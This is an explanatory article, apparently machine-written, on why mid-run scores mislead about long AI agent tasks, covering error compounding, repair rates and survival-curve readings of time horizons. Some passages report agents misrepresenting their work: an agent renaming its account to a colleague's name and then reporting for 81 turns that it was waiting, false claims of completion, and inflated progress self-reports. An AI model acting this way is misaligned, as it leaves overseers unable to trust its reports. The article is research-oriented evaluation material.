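# Evaluating long AI agent tasks: why scores taken partway through a run mislead about the result

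## What a long agent run is and what can be scored before it ends

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act in an environment, observe the result and act again. Agents now take on tasks that need dozens to thousands of actions, such as fixing bugs in large programs or reproducing published experiments. An evaluator gives the agent a task and grades the final result. Full attempts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often grade them before they finish and treat the early score as evidence about the final result. How much to trust that score depends on what it measures and what the evaluator wants to learn.

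### A pipeline repair from first step to last

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 77 test tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. In one task, the agent must repair a broken data pipeline, a chain of programs that reads gridded climate records and computes heatwaves, droughts and rainfall statistics from them. The agent is given a written instruction, an isolated computer holding the code and data, and three hours to work.

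A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. In this one, the agent might first list the files, then read the script that loads the data, then start the pipeline and get an error message. Each of these actions, together with the observation that follows it, is a step. Between steps, software called the scaffold (or harness) assembles the text that the model reads next, passes the model's commands to the terminal and decides when the run is over. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The budget is the limit at which the scaffold cuts a run off. Evaluators set it in time, steps, money or tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes).

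When the run ends, a grader scores the state the agent has left. Here the grader is a program that checks the repaired pipeline on cases the agent never saw. For other tasks it may be a human expert or a second language model with a list of criteria. The final outcome is whether, or how well, that state meets the task's requirements. This outcome can differ from what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

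Final outcomes can be graded on a scale rather than as pass or fail. Li and colleagues score each task from 0 to 1, which allows partial credit for a half-repaired pipeline, and count a task as solved at 0.95 or above. The best of their 15 models, GPT-6-astra, solved 37 of the 77 tasks. Pipeline repairs were among the hardest, making up eight of the nine tasks on which no model scored above 0.2.

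### Why no single number gives the length of a run

Steps are the obvious unit for measuring a run's length, but a run with few steps can still take a long time. In Li and colleagues' runs, Tencent's model hy4 solves a task in a median of 58 steps, compared with 68 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Yet each hy4 step takes 141 seconds, so its median solution takes 121 minutes. MiniMax M3 takes only 23 seconds per step but uses 71 million tokens per task, while hy4 uses 4.4 million. Total tokens also grow faster than the number of steps, because the scaffold resends the whole, lengthening history to the model at every step.

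All of these can be large in a run where almost nothing happens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes, but only its two changes to the outside world mattered: the new account name and the misdirected message.

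Another approach is to measure the task rather than the run. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions with which an ideal agent could finish it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website has an intrinsic horizon of eight, however many actions a particular agent takes. By this definition, an agent that spends 50 actions failing at one simple sub-task is still working on a short task. But someone must establish the minimum, through an expert demonstration or a solver, and the numbers do not carry over between domains. A robot-control agent may break down after a handful of actions, while a web agent easily handles tasks of that length.

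Human working time is the best-known measure of this type. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, paid skilled professionals to attempt its tasks for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and used their completion times as the scale. A "two-hour task" is one that takes a person two hours, usually a person new to the project. This scale doesn't directly measure how long the agent works, which is typically several times less. METR also requires a task to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split the work.

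That last condition is close to what makes long tasks hard to evaluate. Wang, Wen and colleagues define a long-horizon task as one whose outcome depends on keeping state, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors over many steps. The climate pipeline fits this definition however many steps it takes, because a date-reading mistake in the loading script would corrupt every heatwave and drought result computed afterwards.

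The observed length of a run also depends partly on the agent's own errors. A job that needs twenty operations can take eighty if the agent keeps failing and retrying. But a long run is an unreliable sign of failure. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the task set. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) covers 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 bug reports from open-source software. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. In comparisons of different agents on the same bug, however, those that succeeded took more steps on average (44.0) than those that failed (39.6). Hard tasks take every agent more steps, and better agents often spend extra steps on checking. A step count combines the effects of the task's difficulty, the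 agent's habits and the mistakes in that run, and nobody can separate them using the count alone.

No one can tell when a run is halfway through until it ends. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts at 25%, 50% and 75% of each run's steps, which requires knowing where the run stopped. A live monitor has to check at a fixed step or time, when a fast agent and a slow one will be at different stages of the work. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes marking position in a run by stages, each with an acceptance condition such as "find the bug" or "pass the integration tests", instead of by number of turns.

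### The kinds of mid-run score

A mid-run score is any number that an evaluator computes from a run before it ends and uses as evidence of its final outcome. Six kinds are common.

The narrowest is step accuracy, the share of steps the agent carries out correctly given the state each one starts from. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, named one or more words per turn, and asked for the running total. If a model's total is already off by seven and it adds the next number correctly, that step counts as correct even though the total is still wrong. In the pipeline, the equivalent is an agent that misreads dates and then writes correct drought code that uses them.

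An evaluator can instead look at the state and count the share of subtasks passed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of office-style work on a desktop computer, has an average of 27.25 conditions per task. It checks them against the final state, so an agent that misses only a last verification step gets partial credit rather than the same zero as an agent that did nothing. The same conditions can also be checked on an unfinished run. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tracks subtasks step by step, using a language model as a grader (a judge model) to mark which subgoal each step targets and whether the step advances or completes that subgoal.

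A checkpoint grade is the result of running the task's own grader at a fixed point in the run. Li and colleagues ran the grader every 30 minutes, and the average grade rose from 0.29 at the first checkpoint to 0.43 at the end.

An evaluator can also use the agent's own report of its progress, which takes almost no effort to collect. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models do household tasks in a simulator. Before each action, the models stated which requirements they had met so far and which they expected to have met by the end. Late in the run, they overstated their current progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. One model dropped a piece of bread, noticed that its hand was empty, and reported that it had finished eating. The models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate as the run went on, though they stayed too optimistic. Judging current progress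 and predicting the final result are evidently separate skills, so an evaluator should not treat an agent's answer about one as an answer about the other.

An agent's claim that it has finished is a crude self-report. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 92% of these claims came from runs that never passed. This is a share of claims, not runs, and the set-up inflates it because the scaffold sends the agent back to work after a false claim, so a single failing run can produce dozens.

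A judge model can also rate the unfinished run as a whole. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PATR, a training method for coding agents. Every 13 steps, a judge reads the agent's recent steps and rates from 0 to 1 how likely the attempt is to lead to a solution. PATR combines this rating with simple signals such as repeated actions and test results.

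The last kind is a predicted chance of success from a model trained on past runs. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains such a predictor on runs cut off at random points. It ends a new run early when the predicted chance climbs above a threshold or drops below the mirror-image one, and otherwise lets the run go on. The quantity behind any such prediction has an exact definition, which Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, write as

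$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\,Y = 1 \mid h_t, \pi, \text{budget } B - t\,]$$

Here $h_t$ is the prefix, the part of the run up to step $t$; $\pi$ is the agent; $B$ is the budget in steps; and $Y = 1$ means success. The prefix value is the probability that this agent succeeds if it continues from step $t$ with its remaining budget. The same half-repaired pipeline therefore has a lower prefix value with five steps left than with fifty.

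### Why evaluators want a number early

The most obvious reason to score a run before it ends is cost, since one attempt at one task in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* costs $48 on average. Runs also take time. A full METR evaluation takes one to two weeks, with every task run six times because the same agent can pass once and fail the next time. If an evaluator could recognise early which runs will fail, stopping them would free money and time for others.

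A mid-run score also helps with diagnosis. A bare "failed" after three hours does not distinguish an agent that never understood the pipeline from one that fixed everything except the drought index. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the first version of the benchmark, gives this as the reason for grading subtasks. Developers who train agents have a related problem, because the final grade arrives once per run and cannot separate better attempts from worse ones if every attempt at a task fails. PATR uses its ratings to branch promising attempts into several continuations and to cut off poor ones. The final grade remains the reward, so the agent is not trained directly to raise the judge's ratings. On a standard set of software bugs, PATR raised the share solved by up to five percentage points.

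### Three questions that need different evidence

Evaluators may use a mid-run score to predict how the run will end, to judge which of two agents is better, or to find where the run went wrong. These uses are easy to confuse, but a score can work well for one and be useless for another.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how a predictor can score well without looking at the runs it is predicting. One agent attempted two bug fixes in Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solved the first nine times and the second once. The predictor simply gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, as a risk score. Predictors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random failed run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one, where 0.5 is guessing.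 The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. Another 18 pairs come from the same task and tie, which earns half a point each. The predictor ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. The total is 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.900.

Although that result looks excellent, the predictor's within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task by the same agent, is exactly 0.500, no better than chance. The predictor can help decide which task should get more computation, but not whether to stop a run in progress. Forecasts by language models can fail in a similar way. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell as a run progressed, in successful and failed runs alike, and that average confidence in the two groups never differed by more than 0.05. A monitor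 that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failed ones.

Comparing agents is easier in one respect, because the evaluator averages over many tasks and misjudging individual runs does little harm if it affects all agents equally. But stopping runs early hurts slower agents more. If *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* had stopped runs at one hour, hy4, whose steps are slow, would have come ninth instead of fourth. A step limit would have hurt a different model, MiniMax M3, which needs a median of 218 steps to solve a task.

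A failing check shows that a run contains an error but does not show when it entered. If the drought figures fail at step 60, the cause may be a date format misread at step 10. Some measures help locate the error. *Prefix Executability* (2026) records how far a run gets before its first invalid action and how often runs recover afterwards, neither of which the final outcome reveals. The more common method is to have a judge model read the whole record and mark the first mistake. Shen and colleagues tested such marks by restarting the agent many times from just before and just after the marked step and counting how often it succeeded. At 64 of the 95 steps tested, the chance of success was no lower after the marked step than before it. Two of the four judges also found a "first mistake" in eight out of ten runs that had succeeded.

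## How small errors at each step add up over a run

An error at step 10 matters at step 60 only if the agent hasn't fixed it by then. An agent has many chances to make and fix errors during a long run, but the usual arithmetic for long tasks starts by assuming that it fixes none of them.

### The simplest model: one error sinks the run

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps and the agent's step accuracy is $p$. The simplest model assumes that step accuracy stays the same throughout the run, that an error at one step makes an error at the next neither more nor less likely, and that nothing repairs an error, so a single one means failure. The agent then gets the first two steps right with probability $p \times p$, the first three with probability $p \times p \times p$, and so on:

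$$\Pr(\text{success over } n \text{ steps}) = p^n$$

To find the length at which the chance of success has dropped to some level $s$, set $p^n = s$ and take logarithms. This gives $n \ln p = \ln s$, and therefore

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Sinha and colleagues call $H_s$ the horizon length. Small changes in $p$ move it a long way:

| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length with 50% success | Length with 80% success |
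|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The same gain in accuracy therefore adds far more steps when accuracy is already high. Going from 0.90 to 0.91 adds less than one step to the 50% length, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises it from 34 steps to 69. Sinha and colleagues draw the optimistic conclusion that a model's scores on short tests can seem to level off while the length of task it can finish keeps growing exponentially.

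The value of $p$ also depends on how the evaluator divides a run into steps. An agent with an accuracy of 0.99 per action has an accuracy of 0.90 per step if each step is a block of ten actions. Both figures predict the same result for the whole run, but comparing one agent's 0.99 with another's 0.90 is meaningful only if both evaluators divided the runs in the same way.

### Adding repair

An agent that sees a test fail and corrects its code breaks the third assumption. The simplest way to include this is to let the run be in one of two states, sound or faulty. At each step, a sound state turns faulty with probability $e$ (the error rate) and a faulty state becomes sound again with probability $r$ (the repair rate). If $x_t$ is the probability that the state is sound after $t$ steps, then

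$$x_{t+1} = (1-e)\,x_t + r\,(1-x_t)$$

The first term covers runs that were sound and stayed so, and the second covers runs that the agent has just repaired. The probability stops changing when losses equal gains, that is, when $e\,x = r(1-x)$, which gives $x = r/(e+r)$. For a run that starts out sound, the full solution is

$$x_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

With the same error rate as before, $e = 0.01$, and a repair rate of $r = 0.1$, the second term is almost zero after 50 steps. The chance of a sound state after 100 steps is then 91% rather than 37%, and it stays at 91% after that. The next table keeps $e$ at 0.01 and varies $r$.

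| Repair rate per step | Sound after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 91% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Over a long run, the chance that an agent finishes with sound work depends only on the ratio of its repair rate $r$ to its error rate $e$. An agent that makes five times as many errors and fixes them five times as fast has the same chance, although its record contains many more errors and fixes.

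An agent in a sound state hasn't yet succeeded, because it must also finish the work within its budget, and repairs use up steps. The model also assumes that the agent can always undo an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues add a third state for irreversible failure, such as a payment that the agent cannot recall. In their illustration, 3% of steps in a sound state introduce an error, and each step in a faulty state has a 5% chance of making the damage permanent. Without repair, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. With a repair rate of 0.25, about 60% do, but extending the calculation to 1,000 steps lowers that to about 1%. Repair slows the exponential decline in this model, but only preventing irreversible damage would end it.

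### How often agents repair their own errors

Duan, Jia and colleagues (*When to Intervene?*, 2026) studied whether agents repaired their errors in 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. Agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help. In one run, an agent looking up a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake on the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later.

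The share of errors that agents repaired varied widely. On tasks from the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6%. A different agent repaired 32.8% of its errors on website tasks.

These percentages are the share of errors that agents eventually repaired, not $r$, the chance of repair at each step. The timing of the repairs suggests that no single value of $r$ would fit. Half of the successful repairs on OSWorld tasks took two steps or fewer, which would require an $r$ of about 0.3. At that rate, agents would repair nearly every error within twenty steps, yet they never repaired 45% of them. Either an error gets harder to fix the longer it goes unrepaired, or some errors are easy to notice and the rest are nearly impossible to notice.

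*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found a similar pattern in 18 models that answered a series of questions about a video. Models dropped a wrong answer at the next turn 61.5% of the time after one wrong turn, 44.4% after two in a row, and 23.5% after four or more. Some of this decline is a selection effect, because hard questions produce long streaks of wrong answers, but whatever the cause, an error that has lasted several turns is less likely to be dropped than a new one.

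A model also needs evidence that something is wrong before it can repair an error. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had a small model, Qwen3-8B, process a ledger one record at a time while writing down how many records it had seen. Shortly after step 100, Serval changed the count in the model's last answer to ten more than the true number. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When every later message included the true count, all 20 runs were right again within two steps. The repair rate was therefore zero or close to one, depending on whether the model could see the true count.

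*The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), reports that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged explicit error messages in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%. But they also cite a system that completed a million-step task by splitting it into tiny pieces and using error checks and voting on each piece. Under the simplest model, a task that long would have almost no chance of success at any step accuracy in the first table.

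The type of model matters too, but which type recovers more often depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared ordinary chat models with thinking models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. Thinking models recovered from a detected failure two to three times as often on problems that reward step-by-step computation, but ordinary models recovered more often on a logic test that depends more on recognising patterns. An evaluator therefore can't assume that $r$ measured on one kind of task holds for another.

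An agent can repair individual errors and still fail the task. In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they had repaired every error, 18.0% when they had repaired only some, and 20.6% when they had repaired none. Hard tasks probably account for part of the gap between full repair and the rest, since they make errors harder to fix and offer more ways to fail. But the similar rates for partial repair and no repair suggest that one remaining error can cancel the benefit of several repairs.

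### When one error makes the next more likely

The simplest model also assumes that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this with the running-sum task described earlier. They supplied the words and their numbers, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps, not from poor planning or missing knowledge. In the main experiment, each turn was a single step with one word, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

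Of the seven models tested, from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had an error-free total in fewer than half its runs. With a constant step accuracy of 0.99, that would not have happened until turn 69. In further tests to find the cause, models were almost perfect at looking up words over long sequences and at adding pairs of numbers, but they had trouble when they had to do both while keeping a total.

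Step accuracy also fell as the run went on. Old errors in the total can't explain this directly, since step accuracy ignores them. The two remaining possible causes were that models get worse as the text they have to read gets longer, and that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

A longer record normally contains more mistakes, so the researchers had to separate the effect of length from the effect of errors. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled the share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any drop since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of errors rises, the errors are responsible for the further drop.

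Even with a fully correct record, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and adding errors to the record lowered their accuracy further. Larger models largely overcame the first problem but not the second. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were close to perfect at turn 100 after a correct record, but all three got worse as the researchers added errors.

Thinking models did not show this effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training that rewards correct results may weaken a model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. And because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, the model may work out each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer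 to their earlier answers.

Simpler remedies helped less. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Telling models to recheck the total every turn helped Gemma models early on, but the extra text filled up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Showing the model only its most recent turns did help, but this only works when the latest total contains everything the model needs. A coding agent that could no longer see its first fifty steps would lose useful information along with its mistakes.

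Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could sum in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. In these 2025 tests, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If $p^n$ held within a turn, GPT-5's step accuracy would be 0.9999 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be 0.998. All four models are now several generations old, and their successors seem to have no published scores on this test. The results still illustrate how a difference in step accuracy that a short test would miss can lead to an eighteenfold difference in length.

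### Dependence outside the running sum

Adding up numbers is very different from ordinary agent work such as repairing a data pipeline. To see whether ordinary agent tasks show the same effect, Sinha and colleagues went through other researchers' notes on failed runs and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimate that agents did this in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that need web research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulator). Because these estimates come from reading notes, not from rewriting the agents' records and comparing the results, they don't establish that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

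*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers gave small open models chains of up to eight tool calls in which each result determined the next call. They scored each call twice, once with a correct record of the earlier calls and once with the model's own record. In six-call chains, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of calls right with the correct record but only 18% with its own.

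Most of that gap is due to the scoring, because a correct call made with a wrong earlier value still fails to match the answer key. When the researchers gave credit for calls that followed correctly from the value the model held, the penalty for an earlier error shrank to 15% for Llama and 32% for a second model. The margins of error are wide (2% to 27% for Llama), but neither range includes zero. In these chains, most of the damage came from passing along the wrong value, and a smaller part from the model applying the rules less well after an error.

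Observational studies have found that agents do worse late in a run and after errors, but they can't establish the cause. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that GPT-4, in a coding agent called SWE-agent, eventually got 90.5% of its file edits to work, but only 57.2% after an edit had failed. The lower figure may partly reflect difficulty, since a file where one edit fails is likely to be hard to edit on the next attempt too.

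A falling success rate on longer tasks doesn't by itself show that one error makes others more likely because, as Serval points out, a constant error rate also produces a falling curve. One way to test for dependence is to measure the error rate at each step. Another is to check whether success falls faster than $p^n$ predicts, which *Beyond pass@1* (2026) did with 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts $0.758^4 = 33\%$, but the model solved 22%. The gap could mean that errors cause further errors, or that longer tasks have harder steps. The average over all ten models was higher than the formula predicts, falling from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, and it was 52.1% on very long ones.

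### The older result from imitation learning

Researchers in robotics and game-playing had met compounding errors long before anyone built agents from language models. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying recorded actions of an expert, for instance a person steering a car in a racing game. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of the learner's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

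$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost over $T$ steps, $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The learner picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters.

The bound contains a square because the learner can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, each with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and can then get up to $T$ further steps wrong. After the first mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never encountered, with no example to copy. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is ten bad steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no after-effects. Because the number of bad steps can't exceed the length of the task, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of $H$ and $\varepsilon H^2$, where $H$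 is the length. At an error rate of 0.01, this bound allows every step of a 100-step task to go wrong.

This bound is consistent with $p^n$, which gives the chance of finishing without an error. The bound gives an upper limit on the total number of steps that go wrong, so it is more useful for tasks with partial credit, where a run with three bad steps can score better than a run with fifty.

Growth with the square of the length is a worst case. It applies when $\varepsilon$ measures the learner's errors only in situations the expert would have reached, and when a mistake can add a lot to the total cost because there is no quick way to recover. If $\varepsilon$ instead measures errors in the situations the learner reaches, and no single mistake adds more than $u$ to the total cost, Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. When $u$ is small, this bound grows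 only in proportion to the length. A small $u$ resembles a high repair rate, but it depends on how quickly the expert could recover from the learner's mistake.

Ross and colleagues quote an example of the worst case from Kääriäinen (2006), in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last prediction. Its mistakes follow the two-state model with $e$ and $r$ both equal to $\varepsilon$, which means that after an error the program recovers only by making a second, equally rare error. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it makes an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, 47 times the 0.1 expected from its training error rate.

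An evaluator who tests an agent's next step from prepared, correct starting points measures the same kind of $\varepsilon$. The test includes none of the situations the agent creates for itself, where its error rate may be higher.

### What a short stretch leaves unknown

Suppose two agents never correct their errors, and one has a step accuracy of 0.99 and the other 0.999. After 20 steps, 82% of the first agent's runs and 98% of the second's are still free of errors, so a typical run from either looks perfect. After 500 steps, the figures are 0.7% and 61%.

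More data from short runs improves estimates of step accuracy only slowly. In the tests by Noorain and colleagues, one model, Qwen3.6 27B, made no errors in 298 tool calls on its own record. If those calls count as independent trials, the result is compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a step accuracy of 0.99, which gives a 50% length of 69 steps. It is also compatible with an accuracy of 0.9999, which gives a 50% length of nearly 7,000 steps.

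Short chains also hide the later effects of an error. Llama 3.3 70B seemed unaffected by its own mistakes in four-call chains, but six of its seven errors fell on the last call, when there were no later calls to affect. In six-call chains, it lost 19% of its accuracy to earlier errors. A model that does well in a clean setting can also fail in a cluttered one. In Serval's ledger task, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When he put a block of irrelevant text before each record, it lost count in all 20 runs. It still handled the individual records about as accurately as before, so an evaluator who scored only that part of each step would have missed the problem.

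The repair rate is even harder to estimate from a short stretch of a run. After ten steps, an agent with $r = 0$ is sound 90% of the time and one with $r = 0.02$ is sound 91% of the time, a difference too small to detect with any practical number of runs. After 1,000 steps, the first agent has almost certainly failed, while the second is sound two times in three.

Some scoring methods cannot detect when a model recovers from an error, however long the run is. Noorain and colleagues at first compared every call with a fixed answer key. After an error, a model could no longer work out the values in the key, so none of the 580 calls that followed an error counted as a recovery. A model that corrected itself 20% of the time would have produced the same data as one that never did. Scoring each call from the model's actual state avoids this problem, and the researchers could rescore their stored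 answers this way at no extra cost.

To measure $r$ directly, an evaluator can plant an error, as Serval did with the false count, and see whether the agent removes it. The run has to continue long enough for a repair to happen. At a repair rate of 0.02, repairs take 50 steps on average, and an evaluator who checks ten steps after planting the error would miss about four out of five of them.

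## What getting through the first part of a task says about the rest

A short stretch of a run gives a poor estimate of how often an agent repairs its errors. Researchers have looked for related evidence in finished runs by comparing how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. If agents fail less often per hour on longer tasks, an agent that gets through the first hour of a run may be less likely to fail in the second. Two analyses in early 2026 found this lower failure rate on longer tasks, but a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce it even if the risk of failure never fell during any run.

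### Survival curves and METR's time horizon

Survival analysis is the part of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. A survival curve, $S(t)$, gives the probability of reaching time $t$ without failing. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far. For a stretch of one hour, it is

$$\frac{S(t)-S(t+1)}{S(t)}$$

If 80 of 100 runs survive the first hour and 60 survive the second, 20 runs fail in each hour. But the hazard rate rises from 20% to 25%, because only 80 runs are left at the start of the second hour. In the $p^n$ model, the hazard rate is $1-p$ at every step.

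Most of the debate about agents' hazard rates uses data from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected results for people and agents on 170 tasks, which take a person between one second and 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, or a researcher's estimate where there were none. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

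$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a human, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted to that agent's results. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

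Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, results on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record had improved. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The curve could be steeper because it no longer had to fit failures on very easy tasks.

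METR graded each run at the end. The value at one hour on its curve comes from tasks that take a person one hour, and the value at four hours comes from different tasks that take a person four hours. The curve looks like a survival curve, but it does not track runs as they pass the one-hour and four-hour marks.

### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task takes. Success then halves every time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon, $T_{50}$:

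$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The 50% horizon therefore works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This model predicts the horizon at any success rate from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times as long, or about a third, since three stretches with 80% success each give $0.8^3 = 51\%$. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, the measured horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data. His curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two.

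If this model also applied within a run, getting through the first part would leave the risk of failure per minute unchanged. An agent with a half-life of one hour would start a three-hour task with a 12.5% chance of finishing. After an hour without failure, the chance would be 25%, but only because less work remained.

The results for people didn't fit a constant hazard. People succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard predicts 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, an arithmetic slip.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability. He added in a footnote that the agents' curves could have a similar problem if some tasks are harder per minute than others.

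### A hazard that seems to fall

In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard change over time:

$$S(t) = \exp\left[-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}\right]$$

The scale, $\lambda$, stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The shape, $\kappa$, determines whether the hazard is constant ($\kappa = 1$), rising ($\kappa > 1$) or falling ($\kappa < 1$). Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had better scales but not consistently lower shapes.

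The next table compares curves that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Shape | 15-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 0.6 | 74% | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.37 | 66% | 50% | 31% | 14% |

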